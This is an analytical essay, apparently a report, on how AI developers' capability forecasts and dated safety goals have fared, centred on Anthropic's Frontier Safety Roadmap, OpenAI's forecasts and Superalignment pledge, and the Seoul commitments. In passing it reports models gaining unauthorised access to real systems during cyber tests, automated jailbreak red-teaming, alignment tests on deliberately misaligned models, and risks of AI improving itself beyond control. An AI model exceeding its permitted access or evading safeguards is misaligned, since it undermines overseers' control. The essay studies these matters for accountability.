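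The blog post's date is probably too early, but perhaps by only a year or so. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their main model to match a 1.7-times speed-up, its median date for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. That is the month when AI takes over AI research in Greenblatt's timetable. But most of their other methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI requires more than the ability to replace AI researchers. Early 2027 still looks unlikely, then, though a 6% chance now seems somewhat low.

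The result in July 2027 will be weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. If Anthropic's probability was 50% and Greenblatt's was 6%, powerful AI failing to arrive by then would favour Greenblatt by only about 1.9 to 1 (0.94 to 0.50), while its arrival on time would favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1 (0.50 to 0.06). Anthropic could have given readers more results, and earlier ones, by publishing intermediate milestones with probabilities, but a critic wrote them instead.

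### A forecast that was too low

On 6 November 2025, nine days after announcing its intern goal, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems could make "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond".

OpenAI exceeded this forecast ten months later, on 8 September 2026, when it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects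 how much credit the agents deserve, but the result is still much larger than the "very small" ones in the forecast.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

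OpenAI's forecast wasn't wrong if read strictly. AI that can prove VP ≠ VNP can presumably make very small discoveries too, and OpenAI never said that significant ones wouldn't come before 2028. But that is the natural reading, and a research funder who planned around it would have been at least 16 months late. The forecast gives that funder no protection, because early arrival can't prove it wrong.

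Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and METR found that models do best when their answers are easy to verify. OpenAI's forecast was about discoveries in general, including in fields such as materials science and drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments. It could still prove about right for some of those fields.

The case is also some evidence against the suspicion that companies exaggerate to attract investors. A forecast of major mathematical results within a year would have sounded much more exciting, and it would have been correct. Within the same two weeks, OpenAI set a goal for its research intern that it could plausibly say it met on time, and made a forecast about discoveries that was far too modest. So a developer may predict one ability well and another badly, even when the two seem closely related.

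### What a developer can calculate in advance

Developers can predict one property of a model very precisely before they train it. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described forecasting GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models with this equation:

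L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computing power used for training and L(C) is the resulting loss. The term aCᵇ shrinks as computing power grows, because b is negative. The constant c is the loss that remains however much computing power is used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, found the values of a, b and c that best fitted their losses, and extended the curve to GPT-4's computing budget.

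As an invented example, suppose that c is 1.5 and a small model has a loss of 2.5, so the part that can shrink is 1.0. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts this part by 15% among small models, four such increases should leave 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. A model with 10,000 times the computing power should therefore have a loss of about 2.02.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used up to 10,000 times less computing power. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The forecast was highly accurate when tested on internal code that wasn't in the training data. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's coding scores from smaller models.

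The step from loss to scores is harder. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) contains a derivation of when it should work. To give a correct answer, a model has to get every token right, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each token. If the loss on each token falls as a power law, the chance of passing is roughly

P = exp(−kN⁻ᵅ)

where N is the size of the model, α is the rate of improvement, and k is larger for longer and harder answers.

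This formula explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If an answer is 100 tokens long, a model that gets each token right 95% of the time gets the whole answer right only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. The improvement per token is small and smooth, but someone who only checks whether the whole answer is right sees the model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. A developer that can measure the tiny early success rates has some chance of predicting this change.

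Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces it to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. A model that assigns 30% to the right answer fails the question if it assigns 31% to a wrong one, while a model that assigns only 26% to the right answer passes if every wrong option is lower. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

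A developer can't use these methods to predict which dangerous abilities a model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the few tokens that matter for designing a pathogen barely affect it. The formula for scores assumes that one correct answer dominates, but there are many ways to break into a computer network. A developer can extrapolate scores only on tests that already exist, so it can't forecast a danger nobody has thought to test for. Even with a perfect forecast of a score, it would still have to determine how high a score makes a model dangerous.

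Changes in training methods also make capabilities hard to forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. A developer in early 2024 could have forecast its next model's loss perfectly and still not anticipated the gains from reasoning.

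Recent forecasters have therefore looked for measures closer to the abilities they care about, such as METR's task lengths. But nobody knows what task length, if any, would mean that AI could replace programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried using the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers instead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They take the gain above 1 (a speed-up of 1.5 counts as 0.5), estimate how quickly it doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect from full automation. This method tracks something that matters directly, but it needs an accurate figure for the current speed-up, and the developers' own employees know most about that.

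Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are known, and that models often reach the top of leading tests within two years. They think trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws are informative, but advise governments to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of planning around one date.

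### Google DeepMind's trend

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a different kind of guidance. In October 2026 it reported how fast its models had been improving on an internal capability index. Readers can use that rate to make their own projections.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

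A trend has some advantages over a date: it doesn't give staff a deadline to meet, each new model tests it, so readers don't have to wait years for a result, and it gives early warning if progress speeds up. But readers have to trust Google about what goes into the index, and they still need to know what a given score means in practice. Google also has to decide whether a score above the trend line is an exception or the start of faster progress, and its explanation for Argon is hard for outsiders to check.

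Scores on Epoch's index fit Google's finding that its own progress hadn't accelerated much, though this is a rough check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's best model, Argon, scored 166. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives almost exactly 166 by October 2026. Argon was therefore about where the industry's two-year trend would have put it, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher.

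A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. He may have had newer models in mind, or meant that AI helps a great deal with parts of the work without yet raising the overall pace. But a government official who read the safety report in October and the interview in November would have gotten very different impressions of how urgent the situation was. If AI really has become a major cause of progress at Google, the next few models should score clearly above the old line on the published index, which outsiders can check.

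### What developers' forecasts add to outsiders'

The AI Futures Project's record shows how well outsiders can predict AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a leading coding test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They forecast OpenAI's annual revenue at $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

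The forecasters first overestimated the pace of progress, then underestimated it. In August 2026 they said their dates had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they learned of METR's findings about Anthropic. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

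In April, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that some respected researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research sooner than he did. He gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed, but said that it did "count for something". The METR report, which drew on Anthropic's internal data, did far more to change the group's minds, and Lifland and colleagues named it as their biggest single source. One of the group's other methods simply extends a graph Anthropic published of how much of its research AI was automating, and gives a date in late 2027.

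Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. If so, a developer's official date partly reflects whose judgment prevailed inside the company. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic other than Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder, who expected powerful AI as soon as the company forecast.

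Developers help outside forecasters more by publishing measurements than by publishing dates. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in ability, and think developers can measure this automation far more reliably than outsiders can infer it from indirect signals. They acknowledge that a company might not want to be the only one publishing such figures, since doing so could help competitors and attract regulators.

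Anthropic's redactions from METR's report removed some of the evidence forecasters most need. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain Anthropic's faster progress, and this conclusion is a large part of the case that AI caused the speedup. The public version omits the specific evidence for it, 凤凰网 reports.

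## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of eight safety goals with target dates between April 2026 and July 2027. Neither of the dates OpenAI announced in October 2025 was for a safety measure. Anthropic also keeps a public log of changes to its goals. By early December, it had closed five of the eight goals, plus two more that grew out of them. It counts six of these seven as achieved and has "retired" the other.

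### From conditions to dates

The roadmap came out of a rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been largely condition-based since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. When a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a higher "AI Safety Level" (ASL), with a list of required controls. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft and classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

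Version 3 withdrew the promise and replaced it with a set of targets. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic makes a few commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour, but otherwise doesn't bind itself to the industry-wide recommendations. The roadmap sets out the company's own plans, and its goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that Anthropic will grade openly.

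Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. It also thought it couldn't specify in advance which tests and controls future models would need, and had found its old lists "overly rigid".

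These are reasons to drop a promise to pause, but they don't explain why the roadmap goals are only targets, since Anthropic expects to achieve its own plans regardless of what other companies do. Some goals are research problems, which no company can honestly promise to solve. But others, such as writing an internal report by 1 April, were entirely within Anthropic's control. It could have committed to those and set targets for the rest.

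### Risk Reports

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out how Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards the company has, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic can miss a roadmap goal without breaking its policy, but the report must disclose any missed goals and any changes to the roadmap.

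Anthropic has published two of these reports, in February and August 2026. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, so it could not show whether Anthropic met the goals due in the autumn. In the next report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic will have to explain why it retired a goal.

The August report suggests that Anthropic is willing to publish embarrassing findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of contractor chats, and it lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act in ways their developer didn't intend) from "very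 low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic is revealing a lot that it didn't have to.

### The record so far

Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the exact wording of every former goal, including earlier versions. This makes Anthropic's record much easier to check than OpenAI's, because readers had to piece together OpenAI's changing definitions from posts and interviews.

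| Closed goal | Anthropic's stated confidence | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | High, for the report | 1 April 2026, with the follow-up within six weeks of the report | Report finished on 29 March; new goal declined on 5 May |
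| Moonshot 1: list what extreme security would require and estimate the cost | None given | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Moonshot 2: build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | None given | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, under a new name |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | None given | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
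| Make training and testing follow Claude's Constitution more systematically | High for some parts, moderate for others | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards at least as well as outside participants do | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The clearest success is the last one, on red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a "bug bounty" that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It wanted an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined, so it built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounty programme against each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to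 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 results aren't independent, because each question appears three times. But even if only the eight questions count, a system as good as the best human would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 tries.

It is less clear that Anthropic measured everything it set out to. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic reported used only the biological classifiers. Comparing the best attempts also doesn't show whether the system finds as wide a variety of jailbreaks as hundreds of people would. Red-teaming measures how well a filter resists attack, so even a perfect result wouldn't have revealed that the filters were off for contractors.

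The moonshots are exploratory projects on defending Anthropic against the world's best-resourced attackers. The first looked at how the company's main work would run under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical controls. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it from May to September so that staff could work on a broader security goal. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

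By October Anthropic had made the inventory and built prototype environments to test how much the extra security would slow people down. It did not focus on physical security, "in favor of other work". The project description included physical controls, but the specific outputs due in the first phase did not, so a strict grader and a lenient one could grade the goal differently. The day it graded this goal, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the broader goal, which is due in July 2027.

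The second moonshot was a way to check that an output came from a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a model unnoticed. Anthropic's prototype works on live systems, and the company now attaches signatures to all of its internal token traffic, which is more than the goal required. However, it changed the name from "provable inference" to "inference verification", explaining that there are several ways to get high assurance. The change could make the name more accurate, or it could signal a slightly lower standard.

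Anthropic met its data retention goal, but the goal was so easy that it could hardly have failed. Anthropic keeps no data from some customers, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. It finished a report on this problem three days early, though only insiders can judge the report's quality. It then had to either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It announced that it wouldn't, saying that a major project was already under way and that other internal processes would keep it on track.

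Anthropic had the least success with its goal on Claude's Constitution, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It kept the public version up to date and made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of its alignment assessments. It also began checking a sample of training data against the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its arguments for the models' alignment on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal to spend more time considering which goals work best for alignment.

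Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability and only moderately confident about the parts that did. The interpretability work went well, but the red-teaming fell short. One goal is too little to judge the company's calibration, though the result is some evidence against the idea that a public deadline works as a forcing function. Anthropic had already done several limited red-teaming exercises and knew that it needed more. A public deadline should help most with this kind of work, which depends more on effort than on a research breakthrough.

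### Whether the dates forced anything

Anthropic describes the roadmap as a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments to cooperate, and cites the ASL-3 protections as a past success. But that success came from a rule in the old policy that barred Anthropic from releasing a model above the threshold without those protections, so a delay would have cost it money. Missing a roadmap date doesn't hold up a release, so the dates work only if managers enforce them or fear looking bad.

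The early finish on red-teaming is weak evidence that the date helped, because a team that finishes three months ahead probably wasn't working to the deadline. A better test is whether a company still meets its date when it is tempted to put the work off.

The isolated-network project is the best evidence for the roadmap on that test. In May, Anthropic doubted the idea, had moved resources elsewhere and had reserved the right to drop the project after the first phase. It kept the goal anyway, and by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. If the project had been private, managers might well have cancelled it in the spring. But Anthropic moved the public date by four and a half months as soon as it clashed with something else, and it may also have come to favor the idea for reasons unrelated to the roadmap.

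One such reason could be the security incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July and described its first security and alignment changes a month later. The roadmap already included a goal to keep an "eyes on everything" record of internal AI development and have AI search it for trouble, but that wasn't due until January 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Anthropic had therefore identified roughly the right problem in February but set a date too late to help.

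### Learning or shortfall

Anthropic allows itself to change the roadmap as its understanding improves, but says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It is hard for outsiders to check whether Anthropic is following this rule, because a company that can't finish something can nearly always say it found a better use for the staff.

The decision to stop checking training data looks most like learning from experience. Anthropic tried the check, found it redundant, repeated it on another sample and again found nothing. But the check was meant to catch only problems that Claude could detect, so finding nothing may partly reflect the limits of what Claude can detect. Training data problems do occur, and Mowshowitz notes that the August Risk Report covers a case in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

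Anthropic made a defensible choice about priorities when it changed the date for the first moonshot. It announced the change before the old date had passed and gave its reasons. In February it had said that such projects should answer their main questions within about six months, and 30 September was still within that period. The missing work on physical security and the limited red-teaming of alignment arguments look more like shortfalls, since Anthropic gave no sign that it had learned this work was unnecessary.

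A change on 10 July is harder to classify. Anthropic had originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing it internally. Under the revised goal, the 90 days start only when the company deploys a model trained on the changed text, which could be months later. Anthropic called this a clarification. A reasonable argument for the change is that a draft matters less to the public if it hasn't shaped any model in use. But the change also made the goal easier to meet, less than three months before the target date.

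Critics who expect developers to manage to the target can therefore point to several small decisions that all favoured Anthropic: the later start to the 90 days, the use of biological classifiers alone and the word "broadly". Anthropic marked none of the archived goals as "missed". But it published the original wording next to its own verdicts, so outsiders can spot the differences, and it admitted the weakest part of its alignment work. Keeping the old versions public suggests that Anthropic was not determined to look successful.

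The change log lets readers check even small corrections. Anthropic's May version of the roadmap gave two target dates for the moonshots, 15 and 30 September. When the company removed the earlier date in July, saying it was a typo, readers could confirm from the May log entry that 30 September had been the intended deadline.

Anthropic has more direct evidence that dates can distort safety work. Its first policy required a full round of model tests every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months.

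Anthropic writes the goals, decides when to change them and grades the results, much as OpenAI did with its research intern goal. Anthropic has some internal checks. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The company will commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. It could easily ask the same reviewers to grade the roadmap, at least on goals with measurable results.

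### Safety dates and automated research

The roadmap also contains a capability forecast. Anthropic thinks it "plausible, as soon as early 2027," that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. This forecast is weaker than the company's 2025 statement that it expected powerful AI by then, and it gives no probability. But readers can use it to compare the dates of the safety goals with the date of the danger they are meant to precede. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of the goals by that point.

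Anthropic expects its achievements by then to include the moonshots, better red-teaming, automated investigations of attacks, the "eyes on everything" record and regular alignment audits. Its broadest security goal, which it moved staff to in May, isn't due until 1 July 2027. If automated research arrives on the early date, Anthropic may still be hardening its systems, though it recommends that the industry's security at that stage be strong enough to make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers.

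Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year improves models as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would, a year at double speed would improve them as much as an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

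By October 2026, METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, 1.9 times, was already close to that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In July, Anthropic hadn't finished the red-teaming, the automated investigations or the "eyes on everything" record. The remaining goals therefore have little room to slip, though the roadmap hasn't necessarily failed, since an early warning comes before the event.

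The threshold has also changed. The original wording referred to AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this meant faster progress in AI's abilities, not more productive researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady, arguing that a steady pace gives less reason to expect an explosion. The July change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic had to judge its own models against the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but fine. A company that switches from dates to conditions can still adjust its goals if it also writes the conditions.

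### Reactions to version 3

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave the new policy a qualified welcome in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI values the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It hopes other companies will copy them, but worries that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI thinks companies do better to be honest about their constraints than to retain commitments they won't follow in practice.

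This is a good argument if Anthropic would have broken its promise under pressure. But a promise that might not hold can still be useful, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Mowshowitz makes roughly this point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about the old safety levels, which obliged Anthropic either to do what it had agreed or to admit that it hadn't. Under version 3, the company mostly has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, and it also decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy is a plan that relies on readers trusting Anthropic, and that the company broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

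Anthropic replies that the policy was always meant to change as the company learned. In April it also made explicit that it can pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even when the policy doesn't require one. That corrects a possible misreading, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection that nothing obliges Anthropic to pause and that the policy no longer ensures it keeps the practical ability to do so.

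He also argued that the measures planned for automated research were aimed at the wrong danger, because they dealt with theft, misuse and existing bad behaviour but not with AI that improves itself faster than anyone can control. Anthropic has since moved towards this view. In October it added a goal on policies to govern the pace of AI development, explaining that "speed itself could become an important risk factor".

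Outside reviewers have had some influence on the Risk Reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and published two versions of its review, one for the original text and one for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic has gone further than Version 3 requires, since Version 3 calls for an outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important evidence.

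The terms of these reviews matter as much as their number. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR saw much more private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. If METR graded the roadmap on those terms, readers would have much more reason to trust a verdict like "broadly achieved".

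By October, Mowshowitz's view of the company had become more mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's approach looks good if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence, and much worse if the technical problems go well beyond that. The same is true of the roadmap. Its remaining goals would help a lot against theft, misuse and careless mistakes. But when Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's Constitution, it removed the only goal specifically about alignment, leaving just a plan to keep the public Constitution current.

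### What is due next

Five goals were open at the start of December:

- By 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with unusually deep access.
- By 1 January 2027, a system that investigates attacks on Anthropic's products with little or no human help, starting with some cyber attacks.
- By 1 January 2027, progress towards the "eyes on everything" record.
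- By 15 January 2027, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against publishing one.
- By 1 July 2027, a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements.

Anthropic will probably meet the two policy dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already outlines legislation covering embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI development, and the company has begun working with such evaluators. The goals due on 1 January will be harder to grade. "Moving toward" a complete record could describe almost any amount of progress, and investigations of "a subset" of products could cover a large share of attacks or a small one.

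In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company aims to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The delay costs Anthropic more than anything the roadmap required.

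Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders can't check whether a company is satisfied. But two roadmap goals are due on January 1, and Anthropic could make the start of training depend on meeting them. Missing a date would then have consequences, as missing the ASL-3 safeguards did under the old policy.

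## Dated safety promises before 2026 and what became of them

AI companies had been attaching dates and conditions to safety work for more than two years before Anthropic published its roadmap. Enough time has passed to judge four of those promises: OpenAI's pledge of computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI, the safety policies that companies promised governments in Seoul, xAI's deadline for finishing its own policy, and Anthropic's promise to describe stronger safeguards before it needed them. On the whole, companies did better at keeping the promises that required fewer resources.

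### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The problem is how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, search models automatically for bad behaviour, and test its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

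The announcement combined a research target with a commitment of compute. The target was due in July 2027, and OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". The test for meeting it was fairly demanding, because OpenAI would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem. OpenAI also committed to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years, which was entirely within its control.

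OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

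Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the last year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026. Twenty units a year would then be 2.5% of its capacity, and five units a year about 0.6%. Many people who heard "20%" probably imagined a much larger share.

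The pledge later changed. In a summer 2024 post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said in July 2023. But the original pledge was for superintelligence alignment, while "safety efforts" could include filtering a chatbot's replies. Altman also left out "secured to date", so his version could be read as a far more generous pledge of a share of all OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI does have a point that it never promised the full 20% to one team, since the announcement said that "many teams" would contribute.

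Only insiders could check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, and they could lose money by speaking out. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Still, Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously.

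The main damage to OpenAI from the episode was lost trust and staff, although Leike's complaints went beyond computing power and it's hard to say how much this pledge contributed to the departures. OpenAI can technically still keep both promises, because the four years don't end until July 2027. It could then show whether it kept the computing pledge by publishing how much computing power it spent and what it counted toward the pledge. Meeting the research goal looks much less likely, given that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

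### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI and 15 other organisations made new safety promises at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government announced that those without a frontier safety policy would each publish one. The deadline, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

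The text also set out what the policies should contain. Companies would define thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples. They would describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and in extreme cases they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". If their approach changed, they would say so publicly and give reasons.

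Four more companies joined later, and by March 2025 twelve of the 20 had published a policy, by METR's count. The total hides large differences between the signatories:

| Signatories | Number | Published by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a detailed policy in May 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 3 | 3 |
| Other original signatories | 13 | 7 (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI) |
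| Joined later | 4 | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) |

xAI's policy was only a draft, so six of the 13 original signatories that still had work to do had produced a finished document. A more lenient judge might add two of the others. As METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes, IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing that METR counted. The total was still twelve in December 2025, so in the nine months after March none of the companies that had missed the deadline caught up.

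The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, used a stricter count and concluded nine days after the summit opened that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, hadn't met every part of the commitment. Some of the gaps appear in METR's breakdown, where only six of the twelve policies (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Cohere, Nvidia and xAI set neither kind of condition. Cohere's policy dealt mostly with risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, though under the Seoul text, the focus was supposed to be severe risks.

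Of the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues scored Cohere lowest, at 8%, and Anthropic highest, at 34%. A policy that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that companies were being asked to do the impossible.

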